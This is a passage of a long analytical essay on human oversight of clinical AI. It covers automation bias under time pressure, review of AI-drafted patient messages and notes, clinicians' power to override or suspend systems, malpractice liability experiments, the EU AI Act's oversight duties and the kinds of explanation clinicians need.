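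The 7% is a share of all assisted judgments, including those in which the AI was right, so subtracting it from 100% doesn't give the share of AI errors that the experts caught. Some of the 38 changes may also be ordinary inconsistency rather than an effect of the AI, because the experts made their two estimates two weeks apart and no comparison group repeated the task without AI.

Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent. There were 19 in 280 judgments with the countdown and 19 in 280 without it. But it seemed to make them larger, as the experts' wrong answers were on average 27.8 points from the reference value with the countdown and 19.4 without. Rosbach and colleagues rightly offer this comparison only as a description. With 19 errors on each side and a wide spread, the gap of about 8 points has a standard error of roughly 6, so it could be chance. The size of an error also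 doesn't always matter. If a laboratory only needs to know whether a sample clears 25%, a large error on the wrong side does no more harm than a small one.

### How far the experts moved towards the AI

There is firmer evidence that the countdown made the experts rely more on the AI. Researchers who study advice often measure this with the weight of advice:

(final − initial) / (advice − initial)

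Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20% tumour cells, the AI says 40%, and she settles on 30%. She has moved 10 of the 20 points between her estimate and the AI's, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted its answer. She has also crossed the 25% threshold. If the true value is 18%, she has turned a right judgment into a wrong one without fully accepting the AI's figure.

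The formula is undefined when the AI agrees exactly with the first estimate. It also falls below 0 when someone moves away from the advice and rises above 1 when they overshoot it. Rosbach and colleagues therefore used a variant based on absolute distances, which always lies between 0 and 1. It averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017).

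Relying on the AI can be reasonable. Someone who gets independent advice about as good as their own judgment should give it a weight of around 0.5, but people typically give other people's advice only about 0.3. If a countdown makes a pathologist's own estimate worse, she has good reason to give the AI more weight. But the experts also moved towards the AI when its estimate was worse than theirs, though not as far. More experienced experts relied on it less, which would protect them from bad advice but could also lead them to underuse good advice.

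A countdown on each image is also an unusual kind of time pressure, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge. Pathologists usually feel pressed because many specimens are waiting. They can still give an easy slide five seconds and a hard one two minutes, which the countdown did not allow. Real time pressure may therefore do less harm than the experiment suggests, at least for pathologists who can tell which slides are hard.

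### Why studies of time pressure disagree

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, describe two other experiments that seem to conflict on whether people short of time follow an AI more or less. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, people saw the AI's prediction at the start, and those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, people made their own decision before they saw the AI's recommendation, and those with more time were more likely to accept it.

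Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that anchoring may explain both results. People in a hurry stay close to the first answer they have, whether it is the AI's or their own. Anchoring would also fit the pathology experiment, in which the experts had made their own estimates two weeks before they saw the AI's. If anchoring is the explanation, time pressure is most dangerous at sign-off, where the clinician normally starts from the AI's draft.

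In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), participants also decided for themselves before they saw the AI's advice, but those under time pressure relied on the AI more, used its advice less appropriately and were less accurate. Participants who stood to lose money spent 40% longer on their first decision. High stakes may therefore make clinicians slow down, but only if they have enough time to do so.

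All the participants in the two anchoring experiments were laypeople. Mastrianni and colleagues describe a third experiment, also with laypeople, in which participants under time pressure answered faster and about as accurately when the AI's recommendation came first. Their own experiment involved 35 clinicians who treat injured children. Each had limited time to decide, in 12 simulated cases, whether a child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The researchers simulated the AI and occasionally made it wrong.

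The clinicians were more likely to decide correctly when the AI both summarised the patient's information and made a recommendation than when they had no AI. The summary alone brought no significant improvement, and neither kind of support slowed them down. The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when many had already formed a view, so they could use it as a check. The experiment shows that AI can help experts who are short of time, but it can't show how time pressure affected their decisions because everyone worked under it.

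### Time saved and time left for checking

Radiologists usually report faster with AI, but the time saved varies widely. One of the largest savings comes from *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, a study of chest X-rays in routine practice. With AI-assisted reporting, the median time per report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and for normal X-rays it fell to 12 seconds. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, radiologists checking CT scans for blood clots in the lungs averaged 5.3 minutes per scan without AI and 2.6 minutes with it. In *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation*, a neuroradiologist with 25 years' experience went from 1.4 minutes per case to 0.9 with AI.

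AI did not save time in every study. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists wrote reports with and without a model's suggestions. Two were faster with the suggestions and one was slower. Their average time was 105 seconds with AI and 114 without, which was not a significant difference. *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence* reviews prostate MRI studies with widely varying results. At one extreme, the time fell from 170 seconds to 66, and at the other it rose slightly, from 4.0 minutes to 4.7.

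These total times include any reading the radiologist still does herself, as well as checking the AI's work and finishing the report, so they don't measure the checking alone. If the timing covered the whole reading, the checking took at most 12 seconds for half of the normal chest X-rays. That may be enough, since an experienced radiologist recognises a normal chest quickly. But a radiologist who only read the word "normal" in the draft and signed could also have taken 12 seconds.

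To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to measure errors as well as time. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports both from a trial in which eight pathologists judged 658 cases with and without AI. With AI, their median time fell by 18.3% and their accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%, so they did not sacrifice overall accuracy for speed. But accuracy can rise simply because the AI is usually right and the pathologists follow it, so they could have improved this much and still missed most of the AI's errors.

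How the hospital uses the time it saves also matters. At two minutes each, 60 chest X-rays take two hours. At 32 seconds each, they take 32 minutes, and the department could let the radiologist use some of the other 88 minutes for second looks. If it instead gave her 225 X-rays to fill the same two hours, it would be using a study's median as a quota, and every careful check would put her behind.

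### Messages and notes that an AI drafts

Patients increasingly write to their doctors through online portals, and some hospitals have a language model draft the replies. Answering these messages can require diagnostic judgment, because the doctor may have to recognise from a few lines that a patient needs urgent care. Harvard AIM's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* describes a simulation in which the model's errors tended to come from misjudging urgency rather than from wrong medical facts. It also found signs that doctors anchored on the drafts when editing them. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* reports that 7% of GPT-4's drafts would have been unsafe if sent unedited. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the rate for current models may be quite different.

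AI-drafted replies to patients have saved little time. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used audit logs to follow 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so staff had more to read even when they had no reply to write. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, apparently about the same study, puts the saving at about 20 seconds per response and notes that reviewing and editing might offset it.

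*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarises an earlier study of 10,679 replies, in which doctors with access to AI drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying, and wrote longer replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found inconsistent time savings in pilots, although many clinicians felt that the drafts had eased their workload. A hospital that relies on staff surveys could therefore overestimate how much time the drafts save.

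An AI-drafted reply to a patient saves time only if the doctor can check and correct it faster than she could write her own. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers who analysed 146,000 portal conversations concluded that mistakes in drafts can slow doctors down. One of the researchers, Timothy Burdick, says in Today's Hospitalist's *Writing patient messages with AI* that a doctor who has to change 75% of a message may spend more time and energy than she would writing it from scratch. He and his colleagues found that short drafts help because they are easier to edit.

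Even good drafts may not save much time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians changed only about 8% of the content of 24 drafts but reported no significant time savings, because they still had to verify everything they were accountable for. The paper calls this an "accountability paradox", but I don't find it very paradoxical. A doctor doesn't know that a draft is correct until she has finished checking it, so a correct draft takes at least as long to check as a wrong one. Better drafts reduce the time she spends correcting, but they reduce checking time only if she decides to check less.

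Whether reviewing an AI draft saves time also depends on the type of document. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a pilot trial at Kyoto University Hospital in which 17 physicians wrote documents for simulated patients. Those who reviewed AI drafts finished discharge summaries about 59 seconds sooner than those who wrote from scratch, but took longer on referrals. The trial was small, and the confidence interval for the summaries ran from 151 seconds faster to 32 seconds slower.

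Doctors can also make corrections faster by telling the model what to change, but they then have to spend some of the time they save reading the revision. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. Giving the model instructions took less effort than editing the text themselves, but it introduced new errors, and the answers they edited themselves were more precise.

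### Which errors get through

Clinicians seem to notice conspicuous errors in drafts more readily than missing information. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) ran an automated checker over 1,570 drafts. The checker found an average of 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 that clinicians used and 0.69 in those they discarded. The discarded drafts more often had the wrong patient's name or data, or failed to answer the patient's question.

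A few subtler errors, such as failing to direct a patient to more urgent care, were more common in the drafts that clinicians used. The difference was about one percentage point, or one or two messages out of 132, and the clinicians may have corrected the errors before sending. This is weak evidence at most, but it is consistent with *For the record*, a review of software that turns consultations into notes, which says that omissions are hard to find because the reader has to notice that something is missing. In the simulations it covers, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note, which few schedules built around half-minute approvals would allow.

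Reviewers can miss an invented detail even though it is visible on the page. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a draft that recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the claim, and the least experienced one left it in, though a single error isn't enough to estimate a catch rate. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, senior doctors compared hospital summaries after residents had edited them. They rated the summaries that began as AI drafts as more complete, but found somewhat more false statements in them, most of them minor. The residents made over 20% fewer edits to the AI drafts, which saved them work, but they also let some errors through.

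### Too few clinicians to review everything

Some hospital leaders say clinicians cannot check everything. In Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*, Sri Adusumalli of Penn Medicine argues that hospitals can't keep relying on a human in the loop as their main safeguard, because people are bad at staying vigilant over software and "there are not enough humans". Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care says that keeping a human in the loop is neither feasible nor necessary in every case. He expects that as physicians trust AI more, they will not check every summary and citation.

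The arithmetic supports the executives, although they have an obvious interest in cheaper review. The shortage also affects follow-up care. Adusumalli points out that a patient flagged by an AI for possible heart disease then needs an ultrasound scan and an appointment. Jefferson Health used AI to look for neurological conditions in the past year's MRI scans, and its team is too small to deal with everything the AI found. Pfeffer wants hospitals to calculate such needs before they launch a tool, including how many more cardiologists they would have to hire. At that stage, they could also calculate how many minutes review would take.

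When reviewers don't have time to check every draft fully, a hospital can have them focus on the drafts most likely to contain errors. In the earlier example, the radiologist had 30 minutes for 60 drafts, three of which were wrong, and fully reviewed 15. If a risk score puts two of the three wrong drafts among those 15, she catches one error on average instead of 0.4, with no extra time. The score only has to do better than chance to be useful. The traffic light in the second Lahore trial was a score of this kind, and an automated checker could rank message drafts similarly.

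In lung pathology, Guo and colleagues estimate that their model's most confident results could spare 68.8% of biopsies and 83.0% of frozen sections (samples that pathologists examine during an operation) a second review. These results had a positive predictive value, the share of positive calls that are correct, of 100% for biopsies and 99.1% for frozen sections. This is a fairly cautious way to save time because a first pathologist would still examine every case. Using the same confidence thresholds to skip the first reading would be much riskier.

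Any such score can miss errors, as it does with the third wrong draft. The radiologist never sees that draft and so cannot correct it, whereas choosing 15 drafts at random gave each error a one in eight chance of being seen. A hospital should therefore also weigh how much harm an error would do. Two minutes may be better used on a head scan with a 1% chance of a missed bleed than on a message with a 20% chance of an awkward sentence. It would also make sense to keep two or three of the 15 reviews for drafts picked at random. The radiologist would probably catch slightly fewer errors that day, but the department would have some chance of learning which errors its score misses.

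## Who may overrule or stop the system, and at what cost

A radiologist who finds a mistake in an AI's draft needs to be able to correct it. If the software keeps making the same mistake, she may want to read the next scan without it, and eventually to have the hospital turn it off for everybody. These are three separate powers: to reject one output, to proceed without the system, and to suspend it. Hospitals tend to give them to different people, and a clinician who formally has one may find it so burdensome to use that she rarely does.

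### Three powers and who holds them

The physician who signs the report usually has the authority to reject an individual AI output. On the head scan, the radiologist deletes "no acute haemorrhage" and writes what she sees. Her correction changes that patient's care but not how the software processes the next scan.

Proceeding without the system means handling a case as if the hospital had never bought it. This is hard when the software sorts the worklist and every report opens with a draft. The department normally decides whether the software is set up this way, so a radiologist may be free to ignore the AI's answer but unable to avoid seeing it. Productivity targets can remove even the freedom to ignore it. If a department plans its shifts around the AI-assisted reporting times in the chest X-ray study, a radiologist who reads 40 X-rays without the AI ends the day about an hour behind.

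Doctors may also eventually have to justify not using an AI. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* points out that once a validated tool is part of ordinary practice, not using it can be as consequential as using it. *Beyond Automation* proposes the term "professional exigibility" for the stage at which a tool is so well established and accessible that others can reasonably expect professionals to consider it. Once a tool reaches that stage, a doctor who works without it is departing from normal practice, even if she works as she did five years earlier.

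Only the power to suspend the system protects patients the clinician never meets. Hospital management usually holds that power, and the supplier can also withdraw or disable its product. An individual clinician can report a concern, but she sees too few cases to prove that the system's performance has drifted, and a manager may reasonably hesitate to switch off an expensive tool because of one afternoon's errors.

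Nurses often have the least formal power, although they may be the first to see that an output doesn't fit the patient. Suppose an AI warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a patient whose nurse knows that his pulse is racing because he is in pain. If hospital protocol ties the warning to a set of blood tests that only a physician can cancel, the nurse has to interrupt a busy senior doctor to say that the software is wrong, and drawing the blood is easier. Rank can also discourage a junior doctor from changing a draft that her consultant would have signed.

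| Power | Usual holder | What can make it unusable |
|---|---|---|
| Reject one output | The physician who signs; a nurse may need a physician's approval | Extra documentation, fear of a lawsuit, rank |
| Proceed without the system | The department, sometimes the physician | Worklists and templates that depend on the AI, productivity targets |
| Suspend the system | The hospital or the supplier | No access to error data, no staff to take over the work |

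The table describes common arrangements, and hospitals can divide the powers differently. The powers also depend on one another. *Institutional Approval* proposes that repeated overrides should prompt a review of the system. That seems sensible, but it works only if clinicians override the outputs they disagree with. If every override requires ten minutes or an argument, they will make fewer of them, and the hospital may take the low number as a sign that they are satisfied with the system.

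### A suspicious thyroid nodule

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), an analysis in The BMJ, gives an example of the burden and risk of overriding an AI. An endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and sees a nodule that she judges to be a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may undergo unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document her decision, justify forgoing a biopsy and reassure the patient. If she overrides it and the AI turns out to be right, the delay has harmed the patient and she may be liable.

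Some invented numbers show how far her interests can depart from her patients'. Suppose three of 100 patients like this one have cancer. If she accepts every flag, those three get a timely diagnosis, but the other 97 have an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding every flag spares the 97 but delays the three diagnoses. For the patients as a group, overriding is better if one delayed diagnosis does less harm than about 32 unnecessary biopsies, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it does.

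The consequences for the endocrinologist are different. At five minutes of documentation and explanation each, 100 overrides take her more than eight hours. Three may end in a lawsuit, because those patients have cancer and their records would show that the software raised the alarm and she dismissed it. Accepting the flags is much less trouble, because the clinic already has a procedure for biopsies. Most of the other 97 patients will be relieved by a benign result and never learn that she was right before the biopsy. Even a conscientious doctor could therefore start accepting flags that she believes are wrong.

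A hospital does have good reason to require some paperwork for overrides, because some overrides are wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the radiologist caught half of the AI's errors and wrongly overrode 5% of its correct outputs, which left a final error rate of 9.5%. If having to write a justification makes her abandon half of her overrides at random, the final error rate rises slightly, to about 9.8%. But if she mainly abandons the doubtful ones, so that she still catches 45% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides only 2% of its correct outputs, the rate drops to 7.3%.

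So a short note explaining an override might well help patients. Fear of a lawsuit is a cruder deterrent to overriding the AI. It discourages doctors most when a mistake would be most serious, no matter how good their reasons for thinking the AI is wrong, and they can still accept a bad output without explaining why.

### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with an AI

There have been too few negligence cases involving medical AI, so it is hard to tell from court records whether the endocrinologist is right to be afraid. Researchers have instead asked members of the public to judge invented cases as if they were jurors.

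Price and two colleagues argued in 2019 that malpractice law favours standard care and might therefore discourage doctors from following an AI that recommended something unusual. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this with about 2,000 US adults in March 2020. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI to recommend chemotherapy doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or an unusual one of 4,500 mg. The physician either followed the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

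*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and extended it to Germany. German courts appoint independent medical experts in these cases instead of using lay juries, and the experts' opinion is often decisive. The researchers therefore recruited 248 German physicians as well as members of the public in both countries.

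| What the physician did | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected that advice and gave the unusual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted advice to give the unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected that advice and gave the standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

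(The paper prints one of the German physicians' ratings as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

Jurors seem to give a doctor credit both for providing standard care and for agreeing with the AI, and a doctor who did neither fares worst. When the AI recommends something unusual, the doctor can earn only one kind of credit, and the two are worth about the same. A doctor who rejects the unusual recommendation and provides standard care therefore gets no clear protection from doing so. This is surprising, because a cautious lawyer would have recommended standard care.

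Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that the American pattern held up over time, but the effect was smaller in the later study. In 2020, a doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose scored 1.90 points lower than one who accepted it. In 2023, the difference was 0.71 points. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, or the two studies may have differed in how they recruited and screened participants. Either way, the 2020 figure is a poor guide to the risk today.

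The conclusion that doctors can safely either accept or reject unusual advice is also somewhat uncertain for the German physicians. They rated acceptance 0.28 points higher than rejection on average, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.67, which is wide enough to be compatible with a real preference for doctors who follow the AI's recommendation.

How these findings apply to the thyroid nodule depends on what standard care would have been. If most endocrinologists would leave a benign-looking cyst alone, overriding the flag is standard care, and the experiments suggest that it is about as defensible as accepting. If most would biopsy anything the software flags, the doctor who overrides it has rejected both the AI and common practice, the combination jurors liked least. Tobia and colleagues expected the legal incentive to accept AI advice to grow as its use became more common,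 so a doctor's legal risk could increase without any change in what she does. However, choosing a drug dose is a different task from making a diagnosis, and it would be useful to repeat this experiment with a nodule case.

The closest evidence so far on what clinicians risk by overruling an AI comes from radiology. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had failed to find an abnormality. AZmed, which sells radiology software, reports in its blog post *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* that 72.9% of participants found against the radiologist when he missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. According to Brown University, Bernstein thinks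 a radiologist who misses something an AI correctly finds could be worse off than if they had not used AI.

The AI is right in the version that hurts the radiologist. This is realistic, because a doctor who correctly overrules an AI leaves the patient unharmed and never faces a jury. Courts will therefore see only the overrides she got wrong, however good she is at catching the AI's errors.

Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that telling jurors the AI's error rate made them more lenient. This makes sense, because a doctor who dismisses an alarm looks much more reasonable if jurors know that half of the tool's alarms are false than if they imagine it is nearly always right. A hospital that records a tool's false alarm rate and makes sure its clinicians know it therefore gives them some legal protection as well as useful medical information.

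The same group then tested whether the order of work matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who reached the same wrong conclusion, with the same harm to the patient, in one of two ways. He read the scan either once, with the AI's result available, or twice, before and after seeing the result. Nearly 75% of participants thought he had failed in his duty of care after the single reading, compared with 53% after the double reading.

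This result may tempt hospitals, because they can lower their legal risk without making anyone more accurate. Double reading is a form of cognitive forcing, which didn't help participants resist the failing AI in the heart-sound experiment. It also takes longer, as Bernstein acknowledges in an interview with AJMC (2026). If the second look takes one minute, a radiologist with 60 scans needs another hour. Patients might benefit more if she could spend that hour on the dozen scans most likely to be misread, though a jury might find that policy less convincing.

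Real trials differ from all of these experiments. Jurors hear rival experts and argue with each other before they decide, and many claims settle long before a verdict. Negligence also depends on what a reasonable clinician could have done in the circumstances, so disagreeing with an AI isn't automatically negligent just because the AI has a better average record. The experiments are better evidence of what doctors have reason to worry about than of how a judge would rule, but that worry matters a great deal to whether clinicians dare to use their authority.

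### Whom the public blames

Hospitals have a legal risk of their own. Jungmin Choi, Yeun Joon Kim and colleagues studied it in two experiments, with 299 and 602 participants, published in npj Digital Public Health in 2026 as *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*. An adverse event is an injury caused by medical care rather than by the disease. The first experiment compared how people reacted to an event that involved AI and to the same event when it involved only a human doctor. People were more likely to hold the hospital responsible, file a complaint and consider legal action when AI had played a part, according to a summary by the Institute of Metabolic Science at Cambridge.

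The companion experiment compared three ways for the physician and the AI to work together, which Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes. In the autonomous version, the AI did the main task and the physician had only limited oversight. In the sequential version, the AI produced an output, which the physician then reviewed or built on. In the interactive version, the physician made an independent assessment and worked the AI's input into it. Participants blamed the hospital significantly less in the interactive version and said they were less likely to complain.

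The sequential version is essentially sign-off. The more demanding arrangement brought the clearest benefit, which matters for hospitals that rely on a signature to reassure the public.

These results can be compatible with the jury experiments, in which people judged a doctor more harshly for disagreeing with an AI, because the two sets of participants were judging different defendants. Someone can think both that a hospital was wrong to rely on software and that a radiologist was wrong to ignore a correct warning. Together, the findings suggest that a hospital looks best when a doctor is visibly involved, and that the doctor looks best when she agrees with the AI. Both would therefore benefit if she visibly examined each case and then accepted the AI's output, even if the patient did not.

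Participants in these experiments reacted to descriptions of clinicians' involvement, which may differ from their actual involvement. Cambridge Judge Business School concludes that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. A hospital could follow that advice by rewriting its leaflets while still giving its radiologists only ten seconds per draft. The public would then credit the hospital with a safeguard it hadn't put in place.

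### Moving the liability, and the power to suspend

If the clinician bears the consequences of an override while the hospital decides how much time and support she gets, one remedy is to move some of the liability to the hospital. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue for this in a Lancet viewpoint of June 2026. Its summary, reproduced in Pakenham-Walsh's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), calls human-in-the-loop oversight "symbolic reassurance" and gives three reasons it fails: clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from seriously questioning an output, AI can amplify existing inequities on an unprecedented scale, and a single, supposedly neutral reviewer is poorly placed to detect harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.

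The last reason is a problem that extra time could not fix. Suppose the head-scan software misses more bleeds in elderly women from one ethnic minority. A radiologist might see two such patients in a month. She could review both scans perfectly and still not notice the pattern, because it appears only across hundreds of scans that other people read.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose co-reasoning, in which AI is one voice among several in clinical deliberation. They also propose that communities own part of the governance, with the authority to suspend harmful systems, and that liability shift from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

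The case for institutional liability is strong where the institution controls the cause of the error. A hospital that schedules half a minute for a two-minute review makes missed errors likely, and it can prevent them more easily than the radiologist can. If the hospital had to pay for those errors, it would have a reason to compare the cost of more review time with that of more claims. At present it can save money on review time and leave much of the cost of claims to the doctor and her insurer.

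*Institutional Approval* proposes that, for uses of AI that have a high impact or that patients can't realistically avoid, representatives of the people affected should hold formally delegated powers to require reconsideration or pause a deployment. It distinguishes these collective powers from an individual's veto over a shared service. It also calls for a predefined trigger that a named person outside the deployment team can invoke. A small hospital could use an existing advisory body or share a regional one.

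A body like that would avoid one conflict of interest, since the people who chose and championed a system are rarely eager to switch it off. It would still need regular data on errors, broken down by patient group, and someone who can interpret them. *Institutional Approval* recommends that hospitals write the conditions for review into their contracts with suppliers, since these are much harder to add after signing.

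Suspending a system can also harm patients. If the software finds more bleeds than it misses, switching it off for a month to investigate misses in one group may harm everyone else, and possibly that group too. The problem is worst where nobody can take over. According to an extract from the viewpoint quoted by Pakenham-Walsh, clinicians in many poorer countries have extraordinarily large patient loads, so oversight that assumes a human is always available is unrealistic and may even increase risk. A right to suspend is most useful to hospitals that have kept enough staff to work without the AI, and those hospitals probably depend on the AI least. It would often be better to suspend the system for only one kind of patient, or to send those patients' scans to a human first.

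Many doctors and their advisers take the opposite view, that the clinician must keep final responsibility. *Doctors cannot blame faulty AI tool for negligence, legal experts warn* (Pye, 2026) reports that medical defence organisations, which represent doctors in claims against them, say doctors remain legally liable for harm from AI errors even when the technology malfunctions. These organisations advise doctors to treat AI as "just another tool". According to Medical Brief, one of them, Medical Protection, has a framework in which a clinician supervises, validates and signs off AI outputs. In a survey by the company Sermo, 99% of physicians said that physicians should retain final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*.

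There are good reasons to hold the clinician responsible for errors she lets through. Of everyone involved, only she can examine the patient, ask another question and notice that the output does not fit that patient. She might look less carefully if she knew that the hospital would pay for any error she let through. Patients also benefit from having one identifiable person who answers for their care, since a hospital, a supplier and a committee can each blame the other two.

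But the survey shows that physicians want authority, which doesn't mean they want all of the liability. The defence organisations are telling doctors how to protect themselves under current law, and that advice would be sound even if the law were unfair. Their tool analogy also fits AI less well than it fits a stethoscope, because a stethoscope doesn't give the doctor a conclusion or leave a record of whether she agreed with it.

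The two positions can be combined. The clinician can remain answerable for what she could reasonably have checked with the time, information and authority she had, and the hospital can answer for giving her too little of them. A radiologist who ignored an obvious bleed during a quiet shift would then be at fault herself. If she missed a faint one in her fortieth draft of the hour, the claim should be mainly against whoever planned her workload. Courts would have to examine rotas and software logs as well as the scan, which is more work but feasible.

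### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on both the supplier (the "provider") and the hospital (the "deployer"). It classes most diagnostic AI as high-risk.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly governs how the provider builds the system. The people who oversee the system must be able to decide not to use it in a particular situation, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. US rules on clinical software focus more on whether a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation than on whether she can stop the software.

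Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as quoted in *The EU AI Act*, the compliance guide for healthcare facilities. The hospital must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use of the system. Because this duty falls on the hospital, a clinician doesn't fulfil it by pressing the stop button during her shift.

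The Act ties authority to the task of overseeing and does not mention rank, which could matter for nurses. If a hospital names its ward nurses as the overseers of a sepsis alert, it has to give them real authority over the alert, and a protocol that lets only physicians cancel it would be hard to defend. But Article 26 does not require the hospital to choose the person at the bedside, so it could name a physician instead and leave the nurses with no more authority than before.

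The phrase "necessary support" is the closest the Act comes to addressing the burden of an override. One could argue that a hospital fails to support its overseers if each override puts them behind on a productivity target or adds five minutes of unpaid paperwork. A hospital could reply that the Act doesn't mention paperwork time or productivity targets. Both readings are open until a regulator or court decides. The guide lists fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the high-risk duties. These fines penalize the organisation for poor oversight but don't determine who compensates an injured patient.

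Hospitals have more time to prepare for the high-risk duties than they expected. The guide, published in June 2026, gives August 2026 as the date when these duties become enforceable, and cites an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready. In July, the National Law Review reported that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had entered into force and postponed the duties to either 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists individually, such as the triage of emergency patients. The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, including medical devices, so it should cover most diagnostic software.

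## What clinicians need to see of the AI's reasoning

A radiologist with the authority to overrule an AI also needs a way to tell when she should. The "explanation" that developers often promise her can mean several kinds of information, each of which helps with different mistakes.

### Four kinds of access

A clinician may have access to the evidence the system used for this patient, the reasons offered for the output, the system's confidence, and its tested limits and known failures. Suppose the head-scan software reports no bleeding. The evidence shows the radiologist whether the software processed the whole scan or only part of it. The reasons might be a heat map that colours the regions that most influenced the output. The confidence might be a 2% probability of bleeding, and the tested limits might include a poor record on very small bleeds. None of these makes up for the lack of another;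 for example, the 2% probability means little if the software never received the lowest slices of the scan.

*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* points out that clinicians have to interpret different things for different types of tool. The table gives examples for four types.

| System | Evidence used | Reasons offered | Confidence | Tested limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier for head scans | The images it processed, and any it could not read | A heat map | Probability of bleeding | Share of small bleeds it misses; scanners and patient groups in the tests |
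| Risk score for sepsis | Pulse, temperature and blood results, with times and gaps | How much each value raised or lowered the score | Predicted risk | False alarm rate; wards where nobody has tested it |
| Language model that suggests a diagnosis | The notes, results and guidelines in its input | A written rationale | A stated probability, or agreement between repeated answers | Error rate on similar cases; tendency to follow a wrong hint |
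| Agent that works through a case in steps | Every finding it retrieved, and tests it did not order | The options at each step and the result that changed the choice | A probability for each option | Diseases and hospitals in the tests; actions it often gets wrong |

An agent is a system that takes several steps by itself, such as requesting a blood test, reading the result and then ordering a scan. The clinician has to oversee its actions as well as its answer, so she also needs a list of what it has done and what it plans to do next. If it has ordered a scan, she may still be able to cancel it. If it plans to treat a pulmonary embolism with a blood thinner in a patient who had surgery last week, she has to see the plan before the nurse gives the drug. A summary that she sees only after treatment has started would be too late, even with an excellent rationale.

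Showing clinicians more of the available information does not necessarily improve their decisions, and the evidence on explanations is rather discouraging.

### Why explanations can raise agreement without raising accuracy

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 20 wrong. Without explanations, a clinician corrects 12 of the 20 wrong answers and wrongly changes 12 of the 80 right ones. That leaves eight of the AI's errors and 12 of her own, so 20 final answers are wrong. Now suppose persuasive explanations halve both kinds of override. She corrects six wrong answers and wrongly changes six right ones, which leaves 14 of the AI's errors and six of her own. She agrees with the AI on 88 questions instead of 76, but 20 final answers are still wrong.

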